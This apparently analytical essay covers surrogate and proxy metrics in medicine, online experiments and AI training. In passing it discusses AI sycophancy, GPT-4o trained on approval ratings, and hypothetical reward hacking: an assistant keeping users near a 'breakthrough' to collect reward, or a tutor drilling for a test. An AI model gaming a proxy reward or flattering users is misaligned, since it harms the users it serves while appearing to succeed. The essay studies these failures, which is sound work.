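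These studies produce an average for each version of an AI, but training needs a reward for each conversation. This supports a narrower form of the premise. Anderson and colleagues note that validated questionnaires exist, and propose opt-in follow-ups days or weeks later. Even if only one in 10,000 of ChatGPT's 500 million weekly users in April 2025 had answered a follow-up, OpenAI would have had 50,000 replies, though people who answer may differ from people who don't. Critics worry that follow-ups would lead to surveillance. Anderson and colleagues reply that companies should collect as little as possible, and that engagement already shapes people's lives without any audit.

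The argument that late outcomes lead companies to train on dense signals describes what they do more accurately than what they have to do. A reward can be sparse without being late. Reasoning models learn from a single right-or-wrong verdict after tens of thousands of tokens, because the verdict comes quickly and developers can repeat the exercise many times. So delay and noise are bigger obstacles than sparsity. Developers also choose the reward, and preference labels from a single session are cheap. OpenAI's use of thumbs-up ratings for GPT-4o is a clear example of training on approval. The paper's case that companies train on engagement rests mostly on commercial incentives, such as retention targets and usage-based pricing.

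The evidence that optimising these signals fails users is mixed. In an experiment by Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, an AI that sought a relationship with the user lifted mood in the moment by 2.5 percentage points more than one that avoided it. The lift shrank over repeated sessions, and after a month the study found no discernible benefit or harm to emotional or social health, so the immediate lift in mood was a poor guide to lasting benefit. The sycophancy and deactivation studies do point to harm, as their titles report, while the semester-long trial found benefits from an AI built for well-being. Anderson and colleagues also cite press accounts of users who developed delusions, which show that severe harm can occur but not how often. None of these experiments compared users of a model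 trained on approval with users of one trained on well-being, which would be the most direct test.

Training for well-being could itself run into the ladder problem. One proposal in the paper is a model that predicts a user's eventual outcome from part of a conversation and supplies rewards along the way. If those rewards simply tracked the prediction, an assistant could earn high rewards by keeping people permanently on the verge of a breakthrough. Anderson and colleagues point to potential-based shaping, which avoids this, but add that it helps only with credit assignment and that someone still has to specify the long-run objective.

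## Early signals as substitutes for a late outcome

The model that Anderson and colleagues propose would predict a user's eventual well-being from part of a conversation, so it has to use early signals. Medical researchers have long done the same. Cancer trials, for example, often measure tumour size because survival takes years to observe. A surrogate is an early signal used to estimate an action's effect on a long-run outcome.

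A signal can predict the outcome well and still be a poor surrogate. Pupils who score high on an early test usually do well later, but some ways of raising the score may not help them later.

### Prentice's condition

The biostatistician Ross Prentice proposed the classic condition in 1989. As *On the role of surrogates in the efficient estimation of treatment effects* (2020) explains, he wanted a test for "no effect on the surrogate" to serve as a valid test for "no effect on the outcome". His condition is that the outcome $Y$ is independent of the treatment $W$ once we know the surrogate $S$:

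$$Y \perp\!\!\!\perp W \mid S.$$

People with the same surrogate value must then have the same distribution of outcomes whether or not they were treated.

Suppose the owners of the hypothetical tutor use a test after six weeks as a surrogate for what pupils can do unaided after a year. In past records, 80% of pupils who pass the test succeed a year later, as do 30% of those who fail. A new version of the tutor raises the pass rate from 50% to 70%. If Prentice's condition holds, the share who succeed rises from 55% to 65%. But the new version may have raised the pass rate by drilling the type of question on the test. If only 60% of its passing pupils succeed a year later, and still 30% of those who fail, the overall share falls from 55% to 51%.

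The condition can fail because the treatment affects the outcome in ways that don't go through the surrogate. For example, smaller classes may raise adult earnings through social skills that test scores don't capture.

It can also fail when the surrogate and the outcome share a hidden cause, even if the treatment works only through the surrogate. Suppose half the pupils are motivated and pass the early test with or without the tutor, while the other half pass only with the tutor. Then everyone who passes without the tutor is motivated, but only half of those who pass with the tutor are. If motivation also helps a year later, pupils who pass with the tutor will do worse on average than pupils who pass without it, even though the tutor harmed nobody. Assigning the tutor at random does not solve this, because the test results are still not assigned at random.

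### The surrogate index

A single signal rarely captures all of an action's effects. Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, combine several signals into one prediction of the long-run outcome. Their method needs two datasets and has five steps.

1. Run an experiment that assigns the action at random, and record each person's background and early signals. The outcome is not available yet.
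2. Find an older dataset with the same background variables and signals, and with the long-run outcome. It does not need to record who received the action.
3. In the older dataset, fit a model that predicts the outcome from the signals and the background. Its prediction is the surrogate index.
4. Compute the index for everyone in the experiment.
5. Subtract the control group's average index from the treated group's average.

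If the model is linear, this means multiplying the action's effect on each signal by that signal's weight and adding the results. Suppose smaller classes raise maths scores by 4 points and reading scores by 2. In older data, each extra maths point goes with a graduation rate 0.5 percentage points higher, and each extra reading point with a rate 1 percentage point higher. The estimated effect on the graduation rate is $4 \times 0.5 + 2 \times 1 = 4$ percentage points.

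The estimate relies on two assumptions besides random assignment (or a good adjustment for its absence). Surrogacy is Prentice's condition, applied to all the signals together and to people with the same background. Comparability means that people with the same signals and background have the same distribution of outcomes in both datasets. Athey and colleagues point out that earlier work relied on comparability without stating it.

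They use an advertiser to show why several signals are better than one. If clicks predicted purchases when the adverts were informative, the advertiser might judge a new advert by its clicks. A clickbait advert would then look excellent but sell nothing. Adding the time people spend on the seller's website reduces the error, because people who click on clickbait soon lose interest. Similarly, using several different tests protects against teaching to the test.

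The size of the error depends on which assumption fails. Leaving out background variables, let $\rho$ be the share of people in the experiment who received the action, and $\rho(S)$ the share among people with signals $S$. The true effect minus the estimate is

$$E\!\left[\big(\mu_1(S)-\mu_0(S)\big)\frac{\rho(S)(1-\rho(S))}{\rho(1-\rho)}\right] + E\!\left[\big(\mu_E(S)-\mu_O(S)\big)\frac{\rho(S)-\rho}{\rho(1-\rho)}\right].$$

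$\mu_1(S)$ and $\mu_0(S)$ are the average outcomes in the experiment with and without the action, $\mu_E(S)$ is the average over everyone in the experiment, and $\mu_O(S)$ is the average in the older dataset. The left-hand term is the error due to failed surrogacy, and the right-hand term is the error due to failed comparability. No test on the two datasets can detect either failure while the outcome is missing.

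### The test on job-training data

Athey and colleagues tested the method on Greater Avenues to Independence, a Californian programme of the 1980s that helped welfare recipients find work. A randomised trial had followed participants for 36 quarters (nine years). They treated Riverside county as the new experiment, with 4,405 people in the programme and 1,040 controls, and set aside its long-run outcomes. They used 13,725 people from Alameda, Los Angeles and San Diego as the older dataset, and set aside the record of which of them had been in the programme.

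The outcome was the average employment rate over all 36 quarters, which the Riverside programme raised by 6.4 percentage points. The table compares two early estimates of that increase. One is the effect so far, assumed to last, and the other is the surrogate index built from employment, earnings and welfare payments up to that point.

| Quarters of data | Effect so far | Surrogate index |
|---|---|---|
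| 1 | 4.9 | 1.1 |
| 2 | 8.7 | 3.3 |
| 4 | 11.0 | 4.7 |
| 6 | 11.7 | 6.1 |
| 12 | 10.8 | 6.5 |

After six quarters, the index was very close to the true figure, while the effect so far was nearly twice the true figure because the programme's benefits faded. The results for earnings were similar. After six quarters, the index predicted a gain of \$239 a quarter and the effect so far was \$327, compared with a nine-year average of \$249.

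This is a good result, but it slightly overstates how well the method works. The first six quarters make up a sixth of the outcome, so the index already contained part of what it was predicting. An analyst in 1990 also could not have known that six quarters of data were enough, while two would give only half the true effect. Athey and colleagues therefore suggest building a library of indices that have matched long-run results in past studies.

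The full data also made it possible to test the assumptions. Among Riverside residents with the same six quarters of signals, the programme made almost no further difference to employment (0.4 points, with a standard error of 0.8), as surrogacy requires. But comparability failed, because the employment rate in Riverside was 1.1 points lower than among people elsewhere with the same signals and background, a gap about three times its standard error.

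The estimate probably remained accurate because a constant gap between the datasets shifts the predictions for the treated and control groups equally, which makes the right-hand term of the error formula zero. Only a gap that varies with the signals causes bias. Still, the estimate depended heavily on the assumptions. Without surrogacy, the six-quarter data would be consistent with any effect from −18.6 to +12.4 points, and without comparability, with any effect from −7.6 to +19.4. Both ranges include zero, so dropping either assumption leaves it unclear whether the programme helped.

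Hartog, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Many Hands Make Light Work*, call the surrogate index the modern standard, but present evidence from 196 experiments at the delivery company DoorDash that both assumptions fail there. One common reason is that a product change stays in place after the early measurements and keeps affecting users in ways those measurements don't capture. The same would be true of a tutor that pupils use all year. Hartog and colleagues instead predict the effect on day 55 from the effects over the first 20 days, using past experiments that followed a similar course. This avoids the surrogacy assumption but requires many completed long experiments.

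When some long-run outcomes have already been observed, analysts can use the data to decide whether to assume surrogacy. In *Causal Effect Estimation Under Uncertain Statistical Surrogacy*, Liu, Levis and colleagues (2026) start with an estimate that does not assume surrogacy. They switch to one only if the estimated gain in precision from assuming surrogacy outweighs the estimated bias.

### The surrogate paradox

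The surrogate paradox occurs when an action improves a surrogate that improves the outcome on average, yet the action worsens the outcome. Suppose the surrogate is the time pupils spend on exercises, and a new feature of the tutor affects two halves of the class differently. Keen pupils already practise too much. The feature adds 2 units to their practice time, and each extra unit lowers their later test score by 1 point. Reluctant pupils practise too little. The feature discourages them and cuts their practice time by 1 unit, which lowers their score by 3 points. Across the class, an extra unit of practice raises scores by 1 point on average and the feature increases average practice time by 0.5 units, but the average score falls by 2.5 points.

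| Pupils | Change in signal | Value of each unit | Change in outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keen half | +2 | −1 | −2 |
| Reluctant half | −1 | +3 | −3 |
| Average | +0.5 | +1 | −2.5 |

The average signal rises by 0.5 and an extra unit is worth +1 on average, so multiplying the averages predicts a gain of 0.5. In fact the average outcome falls by 2.5, and every pupil is worse off. If $a$ is the change in a pupil's signal and $b$ the value of each unit to that pupil, then

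$$E[ab] = E[a]\,E[b] + \operatorname{Cov}(a,b) = 0.5 - 3 = -2.5.$$

The covariance is negative because the feature increases practice time where more practice does harm and reduces it where more practice does good. The feature affects the late outcome only through practice time, so the surrogate paradox can occur even when no part of the effect bypasses the surrogate.

The reversal can happen even if the signal never harms anyone. *Novel Criteria to Exclude the Surrogate Paradox and Their Optimalities* (Yin, Liu and colleagues, 2016) gives an invented example of a heart drug. In 70% of patients, the drug raises the chance of a regular heartbeat from 2% to 99%, but a regular heartbeat only raises survival from 98% to 99%. In the other 30%, survival depends almost entirely on a regular heartbeat, and the drug lowers the chance of one from 98% to 79%. Over all patients, the drug raises the share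 with a regular heartbeat from 31% to 93%, and a regular heartbeat raises survival by 30 percentage points on average, but the drug lowers survival by 4.9 points.

### Conditions that exclude the paradox

If the tutor's owners know which pupils are keen, they can do the calculation separately for each half and get the right answers. The danger comes from unrecorded differences. When an action works entirely through the signal, the paradox cannot occur if each unit of signal is worth the same to everyone, or if the action changes everyone's signal equally, because in either case the covariance is zero. Data can sometimes refute these assumptions but cannot confirm them, because nobody observes the same person both with and without the action.

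Some conditions are easier to check. Ma, Yin and colleagues (2017), in *On the Individual Surrogate Paradox*, discuss a criterion from 2011 that uses the average outcome $f(s,w)$ among people with signal $s$ and treatment $w$. It requires that the outcome rises with the signal and that, at each value of the signal, treated people do at least as well as untreated people. To see why this works, split the action's effect into two parts:

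$$\sum_s \big[f(s,1)-f(s,0)\big]P(s\mid 1) + \sum_s f(s,0)\big[P(s\mid 1)-P(s\mid 0)\big].$$

The left-hand sum cannot be negative if treated people do at least as well as untreated people at each signal value. The right-hand sum cannot be negative if untreated people with higher signals have better outcomes and the action shifts the whole distribution of the signal upwards. The owners can use old records to check that the outcome rises with the signal, and they can measure the shift in the experiment. But to check that treated people do at least as well, they need those people's long-run outcomes, which they don't have.

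Yin and colleagues offer a condition that does not need those outcomes. It applies when the signal and the outcome are each either good (1) or bad (0). Let $\gamma$ be the average gain in the chance of a good outcome from changing a bad signal to a good one. If the action works only through the signal, it must improve the outcome whenever $\gamma$ exceeds the smaller of

$$P(S{=}0\mid W{=}1) + P(Y{=}1,S{=}1\mid W{=}0)$$

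and

$$2P(Y{=}1,S{=}1\mid W{=}0) + P(Y{=}0,S{=}0\mid W{=}0).$$

For the invented heart drug, these are 0.37 and 0.62, and $\gamma$ is 0.30, so the drug correctly fails the test. A good signal must therefore have a large average benefit, not just a positive one. The test is close to the best possible, because whenever a drug fails it, some process with the paradox could have produced the same data. Its weak point is that $\gamma$ has to come from an earlier study that measured the signal's causal effect, not just a correlation.

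A treatment can improve the average outcome and still harm individuals. Ma and colleagues construct a case in which Prentice's condition holds, the treatment worsens nobody's signal, a better signal harms nobody, and the average outcome improves by 3 points, yet the treatment harms 23.5% of people. Even a randomised trial that measures both the signal and the outcome cannot identify this percentage without further assumptions, since each person appears in only one arm. Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *A Distributionally Robust Framework for Safe and Generalizable Utilization of Surrogate Markers*, address this by scoring a surrogate on the worst case that fits the data. The score shrinks towards zero when the data are consistent with some people's outcomes getting worse while their signals improve.

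### Learning from past experiments

Organisations that have run many experiments can check whether changes that raised an early signal also raised the late outcome. Hughes, Thiébaut and colleagues (2026), in *Meta-Analysis of High-Dimensional Surrogate Markers*, distinguish a signal that predicts outcomes across individuals from one that predicts treatment effects across trials. Judging a new treatment requires the second kind. They recommend reporting the range of errors to expect in a new trial, because an average over past trials can look precise even when the trials disagree.

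*Long-Term Causal Inference with Imperfect Surrogates using Many Weak Experiments* (Bibaut, Kallus and colleagues, 2023) applies the idea to streaming services. People with more free time watch more and are also less likely to cancel, so ordinary records make extra viewing look more helpful for retention than it is. Past experiments changed viewing at random, which separates its effect from that of free time.

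However, simply regressing the measured effects on retention on the measured effects on viewing brings part of the problem back. If the treated group in one experiment happens to contain more people with free time, both viewing and retention look higher. With thousands of small experiments, this shared luck produces a relationship even if no change had any effect. Bibaut and colleagues remove it by splitting each experimental group $a$ at random into halves, 0 and 1:

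$$\hat\beta = \frac{\sum_a \bar S_{a,0}\,\bar Y_{a,1}}{\sum_a \bar S_{a,0}\,\bar S_{a,1}}.$$

Here $\bar S$ and $\bar Y$ are average viewing and retention, measured relative to the overall average. Random noise in one half is independent of the noise in the other, so it averages out over many experiments.

The method still assumes, roughly, that the signal has the same effect on the outcome for people who respond differently to the experiments. In the tutoring example, past changes that raised everyone's practice time by one unit would have raised the average outcome by 1 point. Even with a great deal of this experimental evidence, the owners would have predicted a gain of 0.5 from the new feature, when the outcome would have fallen by 2.5.

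### The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial

The best-known medical failure of a surrogate involved premature ventricular beats, extra heartbeats that start in the heart's lower chambers. Doctors hoped that suppressing them after a heart attack would prevent sudden death. The drug flecainide, which the US regulator had approved in 1985 for a different rhythm disorder, did suppress them. According to *Wide Spectrum of Flecainide Toxicity*, early safety data had linked the drug to new rhythm disturbances, and the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial began in 1987 to test whether suppression saved lives.

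The main comparison involved 1,498 patients who had at least six premature heartbeats an hour and a heart attack six days to two years earlier. Of these, 755 received flecainide or a similar drug, encainide, and 743 received a placebo. The organisers stopped both drugs in 1989, after patients had been in the study for ten months on average. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* reports that the drugs multiplied the risk of death from arrhythmia by 3.6 (95% confidence interval 1.7 to 7.9) and the risk of death from any cause by 2.5 (1.6 to 4.5). A follow-up trial of a third drug also ended early because of excess deaths.

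Prentice's condition failed badly, since the drugs suppressed the extra beats and still killed patients. It is less clear whether this was a surrogate paradox in the strict sense, because the trial does not show that suppressing the beats is good in itself. The extra beats may only have been a sign of a damaged heart. The difference hardly matters to a doctor choosing a treatment, because relying on the surrogate would have led to the wrong choice in either case.

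The harm may not extend to every patient. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* argues that doctors wrongly applied the result from high-risk heart attack patients to people with quite different heart conditions. Unexpected trial results can also be favorable. *Have the Findings from Clinical Risk Prediction and Trials Any Key Messages* credits them with the widespread use of beta-blockers in heart failure. Uncertain surrogates are still used. Liu, Levis and colleagues mention aducanumab, an Alzheimer's drug that gained accelerated approval because it reduced amyloid plaques in the brain, although two large trials gave conflicting results on whether it helped patients.

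### Sensitivity and agreement

Online platforms constantly choose between surrogates. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop of 26 experts, most of them from online platforms. Large platforms run at least 10,000 experiments a year. These experiments typically last between three days and three months, but the results the platforms care about take quarters or years to appear.

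A useful early metric has to be sensitive, meaning that a typical experiment can detect a change in it, and it has to agree with the long-run outcome. *Pareto Optimal Proxy Metrics* (Zito, Greaves and colleagues, 2025) measured both properties for 70 metrics in more than 300 experiments on a large recommendation system. It defined sensitivity as the share of experiments in which a metric showed a statistically significant effect, and agreement as the correlation, across experiments, between the early effect on the metric and the later effect on daily active users.

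The more sensitive metrics tended to agree less with the later count of daily active users. The early count of daily active users agreed best but was the least sensitive. This makes sense because whether someone opens an app today depends on many things besides a small change to its recommendations. A click on a recommendation responds directly to the change but has less to do with whether the person still uses the app next month.

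Zito and colleagues combined metrics into weighted averages and searched for those on the Pareto front, where sensitivity can't increase without some loss of agreement. They then tried one of these averages on over 500 later experiments. It showed significant effects 8.5 times as often as the early count of daily users. When the later count changed significantly, the combined metric had detected this 72% of the time, compared with 40% for the early count. The combined metric never moved significantly in the wrong direction in these experiments, though the researchers had seen that happen in under 1% of cases elsewhere.

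However, "later" here meant the last week of a 30-day experiment, so the results provide little evidence about effects after a year. The best compromise also depends on experiment size. Sigerson and colleagues note that a larger experiment can use a less sensitive metric that agrees better with the goal. Zito and colleagues advise trying a larger or better-designed experiment before building a proxy.

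The workshop's participants often found it hard to beat the simplest surrogate, the early value of the long-run metric itself. They wanted to know why a metric had moved, which is difficult with an elaborate index. But the early value works poorly for rare events such as travel bookings, and where a platform can raise revenue now through changes that make people use it less. Participants also warned that a surrogate index can give margins of error that are too narrow, because the calculation doesn't account for the possibility that its assumptions are false.

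### How optimising a surrogate can break it

A surrogate that has worked for years can fail once people start trying to raise it. One workshop participant gave the example of a platform whose past experiments showed that activity on day 7 correlated with activity on day 60. A team could raise day-7 activity by sending users a notification every seven days, without necessarily raising day-60 activity.

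Suppose that in past experiments, each extra percentage point of users active on day 7 came with an extra half point on day 60, because the changes tested made the service more useful and people came back on both days. If the weekly notifications raise the share of users active on day 7 by 10 percentage points, the surrogate predicts a gain of 5 points on day 60. But the notifications don't make the service more useful, and none goes out on day 60. The real gain could be zero, or negative if people get annoyed and delete the app.

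The earlier correlation between returning on day 7 and staying long term was real, and the team's day-7 data would look excellent. But a user who came back because of the notification is less likely to stay than one who came back unprompted. Day-7 return therefore fails as a surrogate for long-term retention, which is an example of the causal variant of Goodhart's law.

Searching for the highest score makes such failures more likely, as with the wrongly scored states in the second section. If a few of the changes a team tests raise day-7 activity through timing alone, and by more than any real improvement does, the team will pick those, even if the surrogate is accurate for all the others. Training an AI system on a surrogate is also a search for the highest score, usually over a vast number of possibilities, so a tutor rewarded for results on the six-week test is likely to discover drilling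 if drilling raises those scores fastest.

A surrogate can remain reliable under optimisation. *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) describes policies that researchers trained on a surrogate index and later checked against real revenue. Most of the workshop's participants also thought that early and late effects rarely have opposite signs. But they generally agreed that a surrogate works well only for the class of experiments used to establish it. An index built from notification experiments could be very misleading about changes to a ranking algorithm, and it can go out of date even for notification experiments as teams invent new kinds of notification.

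Zito and colleagues refit their proxy every five or six months for this reason. They also recommend a long-term holdback, a group of users who receive none of the changes that teams launched because of the proxy. If the proxy has risen for a year but users who received the changes are no more active than the holdback group, the proxy's gains were not real.

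## How often short-run and long-run effects disagree

Sigerson and colleagues describe a workshop with participants from 15 online platforms and four universities. The participants largely agreed that a change to a platform seldom has opposite short-run and long-run effects on a metric. They also thought that published work exaggerates how common such reversals are, because a reversal is more interesting to write about than an effect that keeps its sign.

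### The evidence that reversals are rare

Microsoft reported in 2012 that it could not find a single experiment in which a statistically significant effect later became significant in the opposite direction. Google found that the short-run effect usually matches the long-run effect at least in direction.

The most detailed public evidence comes from Netflix. In *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2023) analysed 200 tests of personalisation algorithms with 1,098 test arms, each a group of members who received one new version. For each arm, they compared the effect measured over 63 days with a prediction from the first 14 days. They made the prediction with a simple surrogate index, a weighted sum of each member's first 14 daily values of the same metric. If Netflix launched every version with a significantly positive effect,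 the prediction and the 63-day measurement would lead to the same decision about 95% of the time. Using the prediction, Netflix would never have launched a version whose measured effect was significantly negative.

That 95% is less impressive than it sounds, because about 79% of the arms had no statistically significant effect even at 63 days. The early prediction identified 65% of the arms whose 63-day results justified a launch, and 79% of the launches it recommended were correct. Together with the 95%, these figures imply roughly the following for every 1,000 arms.

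| | Launch at 63 days | No launch at 63 days |
|---|---|---|
| Launch at 14 days | 62 | 16 |
| No launch at 14 days | 33 | 889 |

A rule of never launching anything would agree with the 63-day decision about 90% of the time. The 14-day and 63-day measurements also overlap, since the first 14 days make up 22% of the 63-day average.

Zhang and colleagues still make a good case for short tests. Cutting tests from two months to two weeks would let Netflix run up to four times as many, and it would need to run only about 53% more to make up for the good versions that shorter tests miss. This depends on the extra ideas being as good as the existing ones and on the effects of separate changes being additive. The second assumption can fail, as it did in the GPT-4o update, where changes that each looked beneficial were harmful in combination.

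### Where reversals cluster

Workshop participants named three kinds of change whose effects are more likely to reverse in the long run: changes to content quality or relevance, aggressive monetisation in games, and pricing changes.

The best-known examples concern content quality. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment in which Facebook removed some of the quality terms from its ranking formula for a random group of users. The most important of these terms had lowered the ranking of clickbait and "adsfarm" pages. After one month, these users were more active than other users on most measures, with about 0.4% more impressions (items shown to them), but after two years they were less active.

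In an experiment, YouTube lowered the ranking of videos it classified as trashy or tabloid-style. Watch time fell by 0.5% after three weeks, but by three months it had recovered and risen above that of a control group.

Facebook's data scientists saw the same pattern in an experiment that cut notifications, according to their post quoted in *Analytics at Meta* (2023). Users received only a few notifications, chosen for relevance, and at first they visited less. The team suspected that more satisfied users would in time come back more often, so it ran the experiment for a year. Visits slowly recovered and ended up higher than with the usual number of notifications.

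These three cases are credible but thinly documented. We know of them from leaked documents, books and a company blog, none of which gives the size of the late effect. Facebook presumably also changed the rest of its ranking during the two years, so the late result may not measure the effect of exactly the same difference between the groups as the early one.

Microsoft's experiment on the search engine Bing is much better documented. *Evaluating and Predicting User Engagement Change with Degraded Search Relevance* (Song, Shi and Fu, 2013) reports that a random half of 2.2 million users were given an older, worse ranking algorithm for 47 days. On the first day, users with the worse results made over 2% more distinct queries per session, because they had to rephrase their searches. Sessions per user also rose for the first three days but then declined, and the drop became statistically significant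 only after almost two weeks.

The damage was clearer among about 5,000 users who first saw badly degraded results after the third week. They made more queries for six or seven days and then fewer than the control group. Their daily sessions dropped by about 5% in the first few days and by as much as 20% later. They also stopped trusting Bing with hard questions, and the share of their searches for a known website, such as Facebook, rose from about 40% to as much as 64%.

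A company that counted queries would have concluded in the first week that the worse algorithm was better. But the experiment doesn't contradict Microsoft's earlier claim about reversals, because the early rise in sessions was not statistically significant. The significant early gain was in queries per session, which stayed above the control group's. So the two metrics conflicted from early on, and only the number of sessions was much use for predicting whether people would come back.

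Song and colleagues also tried to predict whether a user would have more or fewer sessions the following week. Predictions based on past sessions alone were about as accurate as a coin toss, while a model that included clicks, query lengths and unsuccessful searches was right 72% of the time. The study predicted the behavior of individual users, not the effect of a product change, but it suggests that signs of frustration can appear before people leave.

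The other two kinds of reversal have less public evidence. In games, pressing players to spend raises revenue at first and lowers it once they quit. In pricing, suppose a holiday rental site starts charging more for nights that are months away. It loses some bookings immediately, but a short test may end before those nights sell at the higher price. Airbnb has found that the lead time before a stay can give short-run and long-run effects opposite signs.

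### Effects that keep their sign but change size

Short-run and long-run effects can differ in size even when they have the same direction. When Pinterest added badges, the markers that tell users something new is waiting, daily users rose by 7%, but the gain later shrank to 2.5%. Other effects grow over time. Participants reported that on social media, a change in content ranking takes about a month to produce half of its long-run effect on daily users. If the effect approaches its limit exponentially, a one-week test would show only about 15% of it.

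*Measuring Consumer Sensitivity to Audio Advertising* (Goli, Huang and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment at the music service Pandora that assigned almost 35 million listeners to different amounts of advertising from June 2014 to April 2016. The groups were assigned three, four or six breaks an hour, with one or two adverts per break. They heard between 2.7 and 5.0 adverts an hour, because advertisers didn't fill every slot and the experiment covered only the mobile app. By the final month, each extra advert per hour had reduced listening time by 2.1%. The effect kept growing for 12 to 15 months, and a test of a month or two could have underestimated it by a factor of three. In a later Pandora experiment with more than seven million users (*Personalizing Ad Load to Optimize Subscription and Ad Revenues*), listening also took over a year to settle, while subscriptions settled in less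 than six months.

A change in the size of an effect can reverse a decision even if the effect on every metric keeps its sign. Suppose an extra advert earns \$2 per listener, and the lost listening costs \$1 in the first month but \$3 once people have adjusted. The effect on advert revenue stays positive and the effect on listening stays negative, but the total goes from a gain of \$1 to a loss of \$1. So even if effects on single metrics rarely reverse, the effect on a weighted sum of them may reverse often, and a weighted sum is what a company or a training algorithm usually optimises.

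Goli and colleagues also tried to recover the result of Pandora's experiment by applying standard statistical methods to ordinary records of the 18 million listeners in the control group.

| Method | Change in listening time per extra advert an hour |
|---|---|
| Randomised experiment | −2.1% |
| Simple regression | −3.5% |
| Regression adjusting for past listening, age and postcode | −6.3% |
| Method based on differences in advertiser demand | −11.5% |

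The more sophisticated methods did worse. One cause is that Pandora limits how often a listener hears the same advert. People who listen all day run out of adverts to hear, so the records make it look as if fewer adverts cause much more listening. The records also suggested that more adverts would lead to fewer paid subscriptions, but in the experiment more adverts led more listeners to pay to avoid them. A surrogate index fitted to ordinary records can contain the same kinds of error.

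### AI tutors in school mathematics

In the trial of GPT-4 tutors by Bastani and colleagues, practice grades clearly disagreed with later exam scores. Both the plain version (GPT Base) and the guarded one (GPT Tutor) raised practice grades, GPT Tutor by far more. On the later exam, taken without AI, GPT Base lowered scores, and GPT Tutor largely avoided that harm. Practice grades therefore ranked the two versions correctly, but they greatly overstated the benefit of both and gave the wrong sign for GPT Base's effect.

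According to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*, the vast majority of students with GPT Base asked it for the answer. GPT Base was right only 51% of the time, and students copied its mistakes without understanding them. GPT Tutor made students attempt the problems themselves.

In the platform reversals, Facebook and YouTube eventually saw the effect change sign in measures of activity that they were already tracking. But a school that kept recording practice grades might never have noticed the harm, because those grades measure what a student and an AI can do together.

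The few trials with delayed tests don't all show harm. A week later, students in Contractor and Reyes's experiment still had part of their gain from using AI. A week is a short delay, but the result suggests that the harm in the mathematics trial came from how students used the AI and isn't a general consequence of access to AI.

### Which experiments run long enough

A company can observe a reversal only if it keeps an experiment running after the early result is in, and it usually has little reason to. If a change looks good, the company launches it for everyone, which ends the comparison, and if it looks bad, the company drops it. YouTube's demotion of tabloid videos and Facebook's cut in notifications both looked bad at first, and the teams would have recorded them as failures if they had stopped the experiments after a few weeks.

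Sigerson and colleagues discuss how the experiments that run long are selected. Teams usually stop routine experiments early if they have very large effects, good or bad, so the ones that run long tend to have modest effects. Obviously bad changes end especially early, which leaves less evidence about them than about good ones. Companies also reserve long comparisons for their most important changes, because keeping an old version of a product running is expensive. Short tests have a different bias, since they overrepresent the most active users and miss people who don't open the app that week.

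The evidence is biased in both directions, because journalists and researchers prefer to write about reversals, while companies tend to end experiments before a reversal can appear. The participants' experience is valuable because their companies run so many experiments, but most of it is private. Sigerson and colleagues themselves say that systematic public evidence on how effects develop is scarce. Microsoft's failure to find a single reversal is strong evidence about the changes it tested, for as long as it tested them, but weak evidence about effects that take a year to appear.

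The length of the comparison matters because known reversals have been slow to appear. Facebook's removal of quality terms still looked beneficial after a month, and its reduction in notifications took up to a year to show a benefit. Netflix's comparison stopped at 63 days, so it provides fairly good evidence about whether two weeks of data predict results at two months, but little evidence about results at two years.

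### Small changes and strong optimisation

Most platform experiments make a small change to a product that already works. Even if short-run and long-run effects rarely disagree among the changes tested, they can disagree often among those launched, because strong optimisation selects the changes with the best early results. Suppose a team tests 1,000 changes. For 980 of them, the early effects average zero with a standard deviation of 1, and any gain lasts. The other 20 attract attention in a way that users come to resent. Their early effects average 2, also with a standard deviation of 1, but they all do harm later. If the team launches every change with an early effect above 2.5, it launches about 12. About six of those come from the harmful 20, which made up only 2% of the changes tested.

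The example depends on harmful changes having better early results than ordinary ones. Some evidence from online content supports this. Many participants in the workshop described by Cunningham and colleagues had found that lower-quality items attracted more engagement, especially in politics and health. An internal Facebook analysis from 2020 found that users were less likely to call posts with very high reach "good for the world", particularly those in the top 1 or 2%. In 2021 and 2022, between 60% and 80% of the posts on Facebook's lists of its 20 most viewed posts failed a basic quality check, for instance because the account was anonymous or the content was copied.

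A well-designed ranking can counteract this. In a 2020 experiment, Facebook users who saw posts in chronological order instead of the ordinary ranking got 70% more content from untrustworthy sources. The ordinary ranking combined predicted engagement with quality terms, so the result supports correcting a proxy but doesn't show that engagement alone is safe.

Training an AI system on a reward can also change its behaviour much more than a typical product test does, as the brevity reward did in the experiments by Li and colleagues. Sigerson and colleagues suggest that predicting long-run effects may be a similar problem for chatbots, with changes to the model or its instructions instead of changes to a ranking. But the public evidence they cite that effects rarely change sign over time comes from search, streaming, advertising and social media. It would be risky to assume that the effects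 of training a model hard on an early metric will reverse as rarely as those of a small adjustment to a film recommender.

### Retention and benefit to users

Nearly all the platform evidence measures the long run by retention, or how often people choose to keep using the service. If a change makes users unhappy enough to leave, retention eventually falls, as it did on Bing. But if users stay despite being worse off, the early and late metrics both rise, and the experiment counts as a case where short-run and long-run effects agree. For example, a tutoring company could find that pupils with GPT Base kept coming back for answers, and its two-week and two-month figures would match even if the pupils were worse off.

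Platforms have tried to measure benefit directly and have mostly found little or no effect. According to Cunningham and colleagues, changes in ranking typically move broad measures such as well-being by less than 0.05 standard deviations after one to six months. In 2018 Facebook surveyed 100,000 people to compare users who had its new ranking, meant to encourage meaningful social interaction, with a group that had been without it for six months, and found no difference in general well-being. Instagram found that hiding the number of likes reduced negative social comparison by 2% but did not affect well-being.

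We can't tell from these results whether short-run gains usually come with lasting benefit. Detecting an effect of 0.05 standard deviations takes about 3,200 people per group, and detecting 0.01 takes 80,000, by the $8/d^2$ rule from the section on unobserved value. An effect too small for most surveys to detect could still matter when hundreds of millions of people use a product, or when it falls mainly on a vulnerable minority. The experiments also compare individual users, so they miss effects on what publishers choose to produce.

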